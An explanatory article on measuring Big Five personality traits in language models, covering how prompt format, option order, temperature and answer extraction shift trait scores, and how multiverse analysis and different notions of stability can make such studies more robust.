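# Multiverse analysis and robustness standards for language model personality studies

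## Why a model's personality score depends on how the test is given

A personality inventory is a questionnaire that converts answers to short statements into scores for a few broad traits. The best-known inventories measure the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Psychologists wrote them for people. Since about 2022, researchers have also given them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared the results. One model may score higher on agreeableness than another, or lower on neuroticism.

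Personality studies of language models compare trait scores, and a trait score is usually the mean of a model's answers to all the items for one trait. Producing that score from a printed questionnaire takes about a dozen small decisions, few of which have an obviously right answer. These decisions matter for language models, though they seem to do little harm with human respondents. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of test items, and its maintainers tell users that there is no standard procedure for giving them, and that the order of the items and the number of answer options generally do not matter very much.

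### One item, from the page to the score

The first item on the IPIP's 50-item questionnaire is "Am the life of the party." Agreeing with it indicates more extraversion, so the item is forward-keyed. Item 6, "Don't talk a lot", is reverse-keyed because agreeing with it indicates less extraversion. Extraversion has ten items, five keyed each way. Keying depends on which end of the trait the scale is named after. The IPIP questionnaire scores emotional stability, so "Worry about things" is reverse-keyed. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) score neuroticism instead in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, so the same statement is forward-keyed there.

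The choice of inventory determines how many items there are and how many are reverse-keyed, but the researcher still has to decide how to word them. The printed items have no subject, and most researchers put an "I" in front of them. Some also paraphrase the items. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for testing how consistent a model's answers are, uses two rewritten versions of each item alongside the original.

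The rating scale, the graded set of answers, can also vary. The IPIP's has five steps from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". A researcher can keep those labels or ask about agreement instead, mark the steps with numbers or letters, and print either end first. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) ran three prompts from three earlier studies on ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models. One prompt listed lettered options starting from "Very Accurate", another listed numbered options starting from "Very much like me", and the third had no list and asked for a number from 1 to 5, with 1 meaning agree. In a large majority of cases, the scores differed significantly on every trait. Reversing the options or the direction of the scale also changed scores, although the human studies they cite had found no such effect.

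The problem persists in newer models. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, tested 13 open models from newer families with prompts that differed in form but not in meaning. On a standard 44-item inventory, answers to two such prompts differed on average by between half a step and a full step on the response scale, depending on the model. Changing the task instruction or the option symbols usually shifted answers more than paraphrasing the item did. Their largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they switched reasoning off, so the size of the effect in the leading commercial models remains open.

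Researchers must also decide how to word the instructions. The IPIP's printed instructions ask people to compare themselves with others of the same sex and roughly the same age, and promise them confidentiality. It is unclear what a language model should do with either. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) replaced these instructions with a preamble before the item and a postamble after it. Both of their example prompts begin with an instruction to match a short self-description. One then introduces the item with "Evaluating the statement" and asks for a rating of accuracy from 1 to 5; the other uses "Thinking about the statement" and asks for a degree of agreement from A to E. Researchers often add a line about the answer format. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which compares models with human survey respondents, asks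 for the number alone, while *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) requires one of the exact answer phrases and nothing else.

The model may receive a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation. The researcher can leave it empty, write something neutral, or describe a character for the model to play. The test instruction can go in the system prompt or in the user's message.

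Researchers also have to choose how many items to send at once. Meyer and colleagues sent each item in a fresh context. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that a DeepSeek model returned only about 50 answers when sent all 120 items of an inventory in a single request, and the researchers settled on groups of 20. *CAPE* keeps the earlier questions and answers in the conversation, so each reply can depend on them. Item order can affect the answers in the last two arrangements but not in the first.

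Temperature comes next. To produce text, a model computes a score z for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose that at T = 1 the answer "4" has a probability of 0.35 and "3" has 0.30. Repeated runs will then return a mix of answers. At T = 0.01 the odds of "4" over "3" rise to about five million to one, and every run returns "4". Gupta and colleagues used 0.01 because they wanted the most probable answer, and at higher temperatures they got different answers to the same question. Researchers who use a higher temperature have to decide how many times to repeat each item.

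The extraction method turns the model's output into a number. Serapio-García and colleagues compared the token probabilities of the permitted answers as continuations of the prompt, without letting the model write anything. Researchers can also let the model write an answer and have a program pick out the number, or let it answer freely and have a judge, often another model, rate the text. Even the same method can produce different scores. If the five answers have probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.20 (invented figures), the most probable answer is 4, but the probability-weighted mean is 3.55. Schwager and colleagues, who also used probabilities, cite work by Wang and colleagues (2024) in which the first-token probabilities disagreed with the answers that the same models wrote out. They also cite an argument by Hua and colleagues (2025) that rigid scoring methods make models seem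 more sensitive to prompts than they are. If so, some of the instability comes from how the answers are scored and would shrink under a better method.

Some replies contain no usable answer. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* found many more of these replies from models without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. A few of the unusable replies from instruction-tuned models were refusals. A researcher can drop unusable replies, ask again or fill in an answer. *Augmenting Dialog with Think-Aloud Utterances for Modeling Individual Personality Traits by LLM* (2025) fills in the scale point that had the highest probability at the start of the reply.

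The last steps are recoding and averaging. On a five-point scale, an answer of x to a reverse-keyed item becomes 6 − x. The IPIP scoring rules then call for adding up the values, whereas studies of models usually average them. The two methods are equivalent when every item has an answer, but a missing answer always lowers the sum and may not lower the mean.

Recoding reverse-keyed items can make identical answers look like a personality profile. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested returned the same number for every item. A model that answered "Moderately Accurate", a 4, to all fifty IPIP items would score 3.0 on extraversion, the midpoint, because that scale has equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items. It would score 3.4 on intellect, where seven of the ten items are forward-keyed, and 2.4 on emotional stability, where only two are. The model would appear intellectual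 and slightly anxious entirely because of how the items are keyed.

Administration choices are decisions about how to give the test, and analysis choices are decisions the researcher makes after the model has answered. A specification is one complete set of administration and analysis choices.

### Two models that swap places

In an invented example, a researcher measures extraversion in two models with four IPIP items: "Am the life of the party", "Start conversations", "Feel comfortable around people" and the reverse-keyed "Don't talk a lot". Each model takes the test twice. The two runs differ only in which end of the scale comes first in the prompt, and a 5 means "Very Accurate" in both.

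| | "Very Inaccurate" first | "Very Accurate" first |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, answers | 4, 4, 3, 2 | 4, 4, 3, 2 |
| Model A, trait score | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Model B, answers | 4, 5, 4, 3 | 3, 4, 3, 2 |
| Model B, trait score | 4.00 | 3.50 |

B scores as more extraverted than A in the first version but less extraverted in the second. Option order has no effect on A, but B's answers are one step closer to an end of the scale when that end is listed last. From the first version to the second, this lowers B's score on the three forward-keyed items and raises it on the reverse-keyed one, for a net fall of half a point. With two items keyed each way, the shifts would have cancelled out. A researcher who ran only one version would have no sign of the problem.

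A shift of one step on a five-point scale is plausible. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the response scale on half of its survey prompts and found that average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, where one such step would be 0.25. The answers again moved towards the options late in the list. The paper gives the small size of the model, Phi-3-mini, as a possible reason for so strong an effect.

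### Researcher degrees of freedom and the garden of forking paths

Psychologists met this problem before language models existed. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, gave the name researcher degrees of freedom to the many decisions that a researcher makes while collecting and analysing data. By convention, psychologists accept a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments in which no real effect existed, and let an imaginary researcher choose freely in four common ways:

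- With two outcome measures to pick from, or their average, the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 9.5%.
- With the option of adding ten observations per group after a disappointing first test, it was 7.7%.
- With the option of controlling for gender, it was 11.7%.
- With three experimental conditions and the freedom to leave one out, it was 12.6%.

In the simulations in "False-Positive Psychology", combining four flexible choices in data collection and analysis raised the false-positive rate to 60.7%. The paper also reports the impossible result, from an experiment on 20 undergraduates, that hearing "When I'm Sixty-Four" made them nearly a year and a half younger according to their dates of birth (p = .040).

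None of this requires dishonesty. Simmons and colleagues blame ambiguity about the best decision, combined with a wish for a result. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the problem arises even for a researcher who runs a single analysis. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices about how to analyse them. If the researcher fixes φ in advance, the 5% false-positive rate holds. A researcher who is fishing tries many versions of φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers do neither. They run one test, T(y; φ(y)), but choose its details after seeing the data, and would have chosen differently with other data. A p-value describes what would happen over many repetitions of a study, so it depends on the analyses the researcher would have run on other data.

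For example, a personality researcher might try lettered options, see that one model answers "C" to nearly everything, reasonably decide that letters do not suit it, and switch to numbers. With numbers, the researcher finds a clear difference between two models and reports it. If the lettered version had produced a clear difference, the researcher would have had no reason to switch. Each step is defensible and the paper contains one comparison, but the actual chance of a false finding is higher than the stated one. Gelman and Loken add that this matters less where real differences are large and measurement error is small. Personality studies cannot assume those conditions, given how far equivalent prompts moved the answers in the models that Schwager and colleagues tested.

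### What is different about language models

Running another version of a study takes more participants, money and weeks when the subjects are human, but only "seconds and pennies" when the subject is a model, according to Vaccaro (2026). That paper, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues for committing publicly to a plan before collecting data. Vaccaro tested for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate, in 2,430 specifications: nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. The specification curve, a plot of all the results in order of size, ran from below zero, the reverse of anchoring, to above 1.0. The usual human range is 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could have supported almost any conclusion by reporting only some of the specifications.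 The spread somewhat overstates the problem, because results should be expected to differ across models and questions.

Researchers also can't choose a prompt for a personality test by its accuracy, as they can for most other tasks. As Gupta and colleagues point out, a researcher who wants a good prompt for factual questions can keep the one that yields the most correct answers. A personality test item such as "Am the life of the party" has no correct answer for a language model, so the results can't show that one prompt was better than another.

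The other difference is that trying an alternative version of a language model test can require new data. Most of the choices that Simmons and colleagues simulated are different ways of treating one set of data, so a sceptical reader who has the data can try the alternatives. With a language model, a reader can redo the recoding from the published answers, but someone has to run the test again to find out how the model answers when the options are reversed. By then the provider may have changed the model.

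Unlike a person, who remembers a questionnaire filled in ten minutes ago, a model in a fresh context keeps nothing of the last run. Researchers can therefore repeat a test easily. This lets a researcher search for a version that gives a pleasing result, but it also lets an honest one give every version to every model and report all the results. Those results can show which claims about a model's traits hold across choices that should not matter, such as printing the options in reverse. Telling the model to play a shy librarian should change its answers, and many other choices fall somewhere in between.

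## Which design choices count as interchangeable

A multiverse is the set of all specifications that a researcher could reasonably have used for one question. It includes reversing the order of the answer options, but not telling the model to play a shy librarian, because the answers would then describe the librarian. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) proposed a way to sort less clear-cut choices. They wrote for psychologists who analyse human data, but most of their scheme also applies to language models.

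### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain choices

Del Giudice and Gangestad call a choice equivalent (Type E) if there is good reason to expect all its options to measure the same thing about equally well. They call it non-equivalent (Type N) if one option is clearly better or the options answer different questions, and uncertain (Type U) if the researcher can't tell whether the options are equivalent.

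Only equivalent choices belong together in one multiverse. When choices are not equivalent, the researcher should use the better option and analyse the alternative separately if it is interesting in its own right. When their equivalence is uncertain, the researcher should build a separate multiverse for each option and treat the comparison as exploratory.

Options are not equivalent if some measure the trait less accurately than others. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is signal rather than noise. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that the reliability of a 25-item well-being questionnaire would fall from 0.80 to about 0.14 if a researcher kept only one item. One published multiverse on teenagers and digital technology nevertheless included more than 15,000 shortened versions of its questionnaires. Similarly, scoring extraversion from one item is not a fair alternative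 to scoring it from all ten. Options are also not equivalent if they are used to answer different questions, as with the librarian, or if their estimates differ greatly in precision, as when one specification uses a single run per item and another uses fifty.

### How mixing misleads

Each added choice multiplies the number of specifications. If a study has five two-way choices, and a researcher treats the options in each as equivalent when one is clearly better, only one of the 32 specifications is fully justified.

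Del Giudice and Gangestad used simulated data to show that treating non-equivalent choices as interchangeable can hide a real effect. They created 300 patients in whom inflammation had a direct effect of 0.20 on depression, in standardised units. They then varied the measure of inflammation in 19 ways, the control variables in 16 and the rule for outliers in 4. The 1,216 estimates ran from −0.16 to 0.25, with a median of 0.01, and only 27% were statistically significant. A reader would conclude that the effect was fragile or absent. One cause was that half the specifications controlled for fatigue. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, so controlling for it distorts the estimated relation between them.

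After sorting the choices, they kept twelve specifications. They assumed that a real researcher wouldn't know what role fatigue played, so they split the twelve into two multiverses of six. Without fatigue, all the estimates were significant and lay between 0.14 and 0.16, a little below the true effect of 0.20 because the simulated blood markers measured inflammation imperfectly. With fatigue, the estimates lay between −0.04 and 0.01. The results looked fragile only because fatigue's causal role was uncertain.

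Mixing specifications that measure different things can make a weak result look solid. In a hypothetical example, a researcher asks which of two models, A or B, is more agreeable by default. With an empty system prompt, A leads under one option order and B leads under the other, so the answer depends on the order. The researcher then adds four system prompts, each describing a kind character, which B plays more fully than A. The five system prompts and two option orders make ten specifications, and B leads in nine. Eight of those nine use a character prompt, so they reflect how fully B plays a kind character rather than how agreeable it is by default.

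A lopsided choice of equivalent variants can have a similar effect. If a researcher tests a baseline, nine harmless paraphrases and one reversed scale, changing one thing at a time, ten of the eleven versions may agree even though the result fails whenever the scale is reversed. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman discuss the underlying mistake of taking the most frequent result in a multiverse for the most probable one, although its frequency depends on which versions the researcher included.

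Rohrer and colleagues also doubt that researchers can sort the choices well, because sorting depends on knowledge and judgement, and uncertain cases are probably common. Without a plan made in advance, a researcher could classify as equivalent whichever options support the result. Rohrer and colleagues have social science data in mind, where the uncertainty is often about what causes what. Some choices in language model studies, such as whether to mark the answer options with letters or digits, don't raise such questions, so the objection is weaker for them. It applies fully to system prompts, languages and extraction methods. Del Giudice and Gangestad propose publishing the reason for each classification so that readers can dispute it.

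### Sorting the choices in a personality study

A reasonable set of variants contains versions that a researcher might have used. Schwager and colleagues built their matrix of prompt variants to this standard, describing it as what researchers "might realistically design". Items with typing errors and options marked with rare Unicode symbols are useful for stress-testing a model, but they don't meet the standard because a researcher wouldn't choose them to measure a trait such as agreeableness.

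| Choice | A reasonable set | Could a change alter the trait measured? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item paraphrase | The printed item and a few checked rewordings | Yes, if the new wording is stronger or narrower | Equivalent after checking |
| Item order | Several random orders | No | Equivalent |
| Option order | The scale printed in both directions | No | Equivalent |
| Option labels | Digits, letters, Roman numerals | No | Equivalent |
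| Response format | A number, an answer phrase or a structured field | Not among short answers; asking for reasons first might | Equivalent among short answers, otherwise uncertain |
| System prompt | None, or several wordings of one instruction | Yes, if it describes a character | Non-equivalent across characters |
| Temperature | The deployed setting and values near it, with repeats | It can change which feature of the answers is measured | Non-equivalent between zero and the default |
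| Extraction method | Two ways of reading the same written answer | Yes, if one uses probabilities and the other uses text | Non-equivalent unless a check shows agreement |
| Test language | One language in each multiverse | Yes | Uncertain |
| Handling of refusals | Dropping them, or asking again | Yes, if they are common | Equivalent only when refusals are rare |

Researchers have to classify design choices before seeing the results, and a large effect is no reason to reclassify one. Option order is still an equivalent choice even if reversing the scale moves a model's score by a full point. The shift is then a prompt artefact, a change in answers caused by something that should be irrelevant to the trait. Excluding option order because it "changes the answer" removes the evidence that the score is unstable.

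Paraphrases need checking for strength as well as meaning. *CAPE* rewords "Worry about things" as "Have anxiety about situations" and "Stress over issues". The researchers checked their paraphrases by hand, but some readers would take "have anxiety" to mean a clinical condition, which people can worry without having. Schwager and colleagues point out that equivalence is easiest to dispute for wording, but that these disputes also matter least, since rewording usually changed the answers least.

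*CAPE* tested three item orders in a shared context, the only setting where order can matter: random, grouped by trait, and rotating through the five traits. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo gave similar profiles in all three, but the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed with the order, particularly when items were grouped by trait.

The choice between a shared context and a fresh one for each item matters more. *CAPE* replaced every earlier answer in the conversation with option C. The four models normally chose C two or three times in 120 items. With the altered history, the two GPT models chose it 30 to 35 times and the other two chose it every time. A score from a shared context therefore partly reflects how strongly a model imitates its earlier answers, so the two arrangements belong in separate multiverses. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may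 imitate less.

Option orders should count as interchangeable only if they keep the rating scale's steps in sequence. Reversing the scale does this, but *CAPE* also used the order C, B, D, A, E. A scale with its steps out of sequence is harder to read as a scale, and few researchers would print one.

In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) compared three response-format instructions: one written as if for a human respondent, one with added guidance for language models, and one that also required JSON, a structured data format. A rule-based program failed to match 1.99%, 1.53% and 1.17% of the replies, respectively, to an answer option. Schelb and colleagues chose JSON because it left the fewest replies unmatched. That is a good reason because it doesn't depend on the trait scores, but the comparison doesn't show that the three formats produce the same scores.

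It is uncertain whether test language counts as an interchangeable choice, because a translation changes every word of the instrument. "Am the life of the party" is an idiom, and a translator has to choose between a literal version and a local idiom that may be milder or stronger. The model has also learned from different text in each language and may answer differently for that reason. A researcher can't tell from the scores alone whether a difference between English and Spanish comes from the translation or the model. With a separate multiverse for each language, the researcher doesn't have to assume either explanation.

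The right treatment of refusals depends on how many there are. If a model answers six of ten items with a recoded mean of 4.5 and refuses the other four, dropping the refusals gives a score of 4.5, while filling in the midpoint of 3 gives 3.9. If it refused 2% of the items on a long scale and had the same mean on the rest, the two scores would differ by 0.03. When refusals are common, the answered items are also unlikely to be a fair sample of the scale, because models tend to refuse sensitive items.

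### Hard cases

A persona in the system prompt is part of what the researcher is measuring. Schwager and colleagues treated their five personas as the targets of the assessment and five wordings of each persona as interchangeable. A line such as "You are a helpful assistant" is harder to classify because it looks neutral but names a role, and helpfulness is close to agreeableness. A researcher who wants to describe the bare model should run it with and without the line and report the two results separately. If the claim is about a commercial product, every specification should include the product's own system prompt.

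The instructions "answer as an AI" and "answer as yourself" may pick out different respondents. An AI doesn't go to parties, so a model answering as one could reasonably reject "Am the life of the party" for a reason unrelated to introversion. "Yourself" doesn't specify whether the model should describe software, an assistant's manner in conversation or an imagined person. The two instructions are non-equivalent because averaging their results would mix answers about different things. The researcher should choose the one that matches the study's claim.

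Negating an item keeps its subject but reverses its direction. *CAPE* uses "Do not like poetry" to score low openness. If a researcher also wrote "Like poetry" and recoded one of the two, a model with a settled view should get the same score from both, but a model that tends to agree with everything would get opposite scores. A respondent with no feelings about poetry could also reject both statements. Negation is therefore not a paraphrase, and it is uncertain whether the two versions are equivalent. Researchers learn more by putting both in the same specification than by treating them as alternatives, for reasons related to balanced keying.

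Temperature 0 and the deployed default measure different features of the same set of probabilities. With the probabilities invented earlier (0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.20 for the answers 1 to 5), temperature 0 always returns 4, while the average over many runs is about 3.65 at a temperature of 0.7 and 3.55 at 1. The two higher settings could share a multiverse, but temperature 0 belongs in a separate one. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) used temperature 0 so that any change in an answer would come from the prompt rather than from sampling. However, temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. In *CAPE*, GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer in three identical runs for only 84% of the items. A claim about what users encounter needs the default setting and enough repeats to average out the sampling.

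### Token probabilities and written answers

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) provides early evidence that extraction methods disagree. It tested six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on 414 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, asking each question ten times with the options shuffled. It compared the option letter most likely to be the reply's first token with the answer the model went on to write. The two differed 66.2% of the time in the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% of the time in the largest.

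Refusals caused part of the mismatch. The smallest Llama 2 model refused 51.4% of the questions, but the first-token probabilities still gave a letter for each one. Models also opened their replies with words such as "Sure", so the first token was not an answer. Telling a model to start with a letter reduced the mismatch in most cases but did not remove it. Showing an example reply made the mismatch worse. When the example was "C", the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32% under the strictest instruction.

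When Wang and colleagues shuffled the options, the written answers were steadier than the probabilities in five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust, except in one Mistral model, where the two methods usually agreed and were about equally robust. But researchers must also choose how to identify the answer in the text. In Wang and colleagues' test, simple string matching identified it correctly only 55% of the time, whereas a classifier they trained to do so reached 99%.

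These results came from models that are now old. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested somewhat newer ones, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and generalized the finding. They claim that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from strict scoring. If a prompt leads a model to write the right answer in an unexpected form, a rigid method marks it wrong, and the model appears to have changed its answer. They ran seven models on six sets of questions with twelve prompt templates, and scored the results both by the usual strict methods and with a second model as judge.

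On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 0.28 under strict scoring and 0.005 with the judge. The average correlation between rankings of four open models under different templates, where 1 means an identical order, rose from 0.30 with strict scoring to 0.92 with the judge. On mathematics problems, where the strict method recognised equivalent expressions, its rankings were as steady as the judge's. The instability therefore comes from poor matching rather than from the use of fixed rules.

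The argument has limits that matter for personality research. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. A model's accuracy can also stay steady across templates while its answers to individual questions change. Human annotators checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 ARC questions and found that for 14% of the questions, at least one of the twelve templates changed whether the answer was correct.

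The tasks that Hua and colleagues used all have right answers, and the judge had those answers. A judge scoring a personality item can match "that's fairly true of me" to "Moderately Accurate", but it has no answer key, and choosing between neighbouring steps on a scale is harder than recognising a correct answer. A better judge also can't help when a model returns a plain "4" under one prompt and a plain "2" under another.

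Together, these studies support using written answers for any claim about how a model behaves. Token probabilities remain useful for models that can't follow instructions, or for measuring how uncertain a model is. Because the mismatch varied so much between models, a researcher who mixes the two methods, or relies on probabilities alone, could report a difference between two models that doesn't appear in their written answers.

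### Which choices move the answers most

Kamal and colleagues compared several of these choices in one design. They tested models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) on three sets of questions with correct answers and three sets about opinions and values: the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey. The opinion questions resemble personality items in having no correct answer, though most are not personality items themselves. Every prompt required the model to select one labelled option.

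For each question, model and type of change, they computed the consistency

C = max n(y) / N

where N is the number of valid prompt variants and n(y) is the number of variants that produced answer y. If seven of ten variants give the same answer, C is 0.7.

| Change to the prompt | All questions | Questions with correct answers | Opinion and value questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.407 | 0.485 | 0.328 |
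| Option labels | 0.799 | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Format and layout | 0.808 | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.913 | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.935 | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.936 | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Changing how the answer options were presented affected responses more than changing the wording did, and the difference was larger for opinion questions. The effect of each type of change also varied between models, and Qwen was generally the most stable when the order of the options changed. The study ran the models at temperature 0. It named only the model families, so readers can't tell whether larger models did better.

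The figure for option order is hard to interpret because Kamal and colleagues describe mapping substituted labels back to their original meanings, but don't describe doing the same for reordered answers to opinion questions. If they compared letters rather than content, a model that kept choosing "Agree" as it moved from A to D would count as inconsistent, and a low consistency figure would suggest stable answers.

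The results on questions with correct answers give a reason to suspect that the study did not track the content of answers. If it had, consistency could not be lower than accuracy, because the correct answer is one of the answers counted. A consistency of 0.485 would then mean that the models averaged at most 48.5% correct. Hua and colleagues found accuracies of 83% to 90% on ARC-Challenge, one of the same three question sets, for small models from the same four families. Either Kamal and colleagues' models did very badly on the other two sets, or some of the measured inconsistency is a counting error.

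Older evidence from actual personality items also supports keeping option order near the top of the list. With each item in a fresh context, *CAPE* measured how often a model gave the same score under three versions of the prompt. Changing the option order produced the lowest agreement, or tied for the lowest, in five of seven models. Changing the instruction produced the lowest agreement in the other two, both large Llama models. For GPT-4 Turbo, agreement was 45% with different option orders, 53% with different instructions and 54% with paraphrased items. The scrambled scale probably accounts for some of the effect of option order.

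A researcher who can run only a few variants should start with both directions of the scale and two or three instructions, then add different labels and formats. This would be a stronger test than a dozen paraphrases under one option order, even though the paraphrases would make a larger multiverse.

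## What it means for a trait score to be stable

Researchers disagree about whether language models have stable personality scores. Some report large shifts between equivalent prompts, while others report consistent profiles, sometimes for the same model. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "stable", which can refer to at least four properties, and a model's scores can have some of these without the others.

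### Four kinds of stability

Repeatability means that a model gets the same trait score when a researcher runs the same specification again. A simple measure is the standard deviation of the score across repeated runs.

Prompt stability means that a model gets the same score under prompts that should be interchangeable, such as two that differ only in the direction of the rating scale. The measure is the standard deviation or range of the scores across those prompts.

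Rank stability means that several models keep the same order when the prompt changes. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks under the two prompts. A value of 1 means the models rank in the same order under both prompts, and −1 means the order is fully reversed.

Recognisability means that a model's answers are regular enough to identify it. A researcher tests this by training a classifier on labelled runs from several models, then counting how often it correctly identifies the model that produced each new, unlabelled run. With n models, random guessing is right 1/n of the time.

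In this invented example, four models take an agreeableness test twice under each of two prompts:

| Model | Prompt 1, run 1 | Prompt 1, run 2 | Prompt 2, run 1 | Prompt 2, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| C | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| D | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

Models A and B get the same scores on identical runs, but both drop a full point when the prompt changes. D averages 3.0 under both prompts, but its score varies by 0.6 between identical runs. C's score never changes, but C rises from third to first because A and B fall below it. A model's rank depends on the other models' scores as well as its own, and the rank correlation between the two prompts is only 0.4.

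Suppose a program stores the scores from the first run and matches each new score to the nearest stored one. It identifies all four models in the second run of prompt 1. Under prompt 2 it matches A to C and B to D, so it identifies half the models correctly.

Real classifiers have an easier task because they use the answers to every item. If one model answers two extraversion items with 5 and 1 and another answers both with 3, they have the same trait score but are easy to tell apart. A classifier can therefore recognise models even if their traits don't differ.

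Different claims need different kinds of stability. A claim that a model scores 4.2 on agreeableness requires prompt stability. A claim that one model is more agreeable than another requires their order to hold across prompts, even if both scores change. Recognisability is enough to detect that a provider has replaced one model with another.

### The early dispute

Gupta and colleagues tested prompt stability in 2023. Their questionnaire had 60 items for each trait, and they compared the item scores under pairs of prompts. For ChatGPT, the scores differed by a statistically significant amount in 29 of 30 comparisons. For the Llama 2 models with 70, 13 and 7 billion parameters, they did so in 19, 26 and 24 comparisons, respectively.

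Half of these comparisons concern option order. As the paper describes them, however, they set one reversed prompt against a different reversed prompt, so they don't isolate the effect of reversing. The published scores allow the direct comparison. These are the scores for openness:

| Model | Lettered options | Lettered, reversed | Numbered options | Numbered, reversed | No option list | No list, reversed |
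|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.48 | 4.03 | 3.32 | 3.68 | 2.57 | 3.60 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.29 | 4.40 | 3.11 | 3.36 | 3.90 | 3.37 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.00 | 3.98 | 2.11 | 3.81 | 4.43 | 3.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.55 | 3.07 | 2.85 | 2.87 | 3.07 | 4.31 |

Gupta and colleagues did not analyse rankings, but the table shows that the rankings changed too. ChatGPT is the most open of the four models with lettered options and the least open with no option list. The rank correlation between a prompt and its reversal is 0.8 with lettered options, −0.2 with numbered options and −0.8 with no list. Four models are too few for a precise estimate, but rank stability here is poor.

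These numbers probably don't measure openness at all. Under the reversed lettered prompt, Llama 2 13B scored 3.98 on openness, with a standard deviation of 0.13 across the 60 items. The openness items include reverse-keyed statements such as "Dislike changes". If the model had chosen "Moderately Accurate" throughout, recoding would have turned some of the 4s into 2s and produced a much larger spread. Either the model disagreed moderately with nearly every reverse-keyed item, or the study averaged the answers without recoding them. The second explanation seems more likely because ChatGPT scored between 3.93 and 4.05 on all five traits, including neuroticism, under the same prompt. If so, the table mostly shows how a preference for certain answers varies with the format.

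Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they treat as the model Gupta and colleagues had tested. They also examined prompt stability, but on a much larger scale, combining five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of option label and two option orders for 2,500 settings per model. In each setting they shuffled the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory and sent 17 to 27 of them at a time, at temperature 0.

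They judged stability by comparing the spread of a model's scores across settings with the spread of scores among people. The table gives both as standard deviations.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
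| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| People | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores varied less than people's on all five traits. GPT-4 Turbo's varied more than people's on three of them, yet Huang and colleagues list it among the models with stable responses.

The standard is also too lenient. The figures for people measure how much individuals differ from one another. If changing the prompt moves one model's score that much, the model is about as consistent as a group of different people. A fairer comparison is with one person who retakes the test. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80 (an assumed but ordinary value) and people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, one person's scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 × √(1 − 0.80) = 0.31. By the same calculation, all four models varied more on every trait than a single person would.

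Huang and colleagues also averaged the scores for each choice, such as one language or one kind of label, and compared that average with the average for all the alternatives. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two averages differed by more than 0.15 in only seven of 135 comparisons. These averages can hide the effects of combinations. About 3% of the model's results were outliers, and nearly all came from settings that combined numbered options, a descending scale and either Arabic or Chinese. None of these choices looked very harmful when averaged separately.

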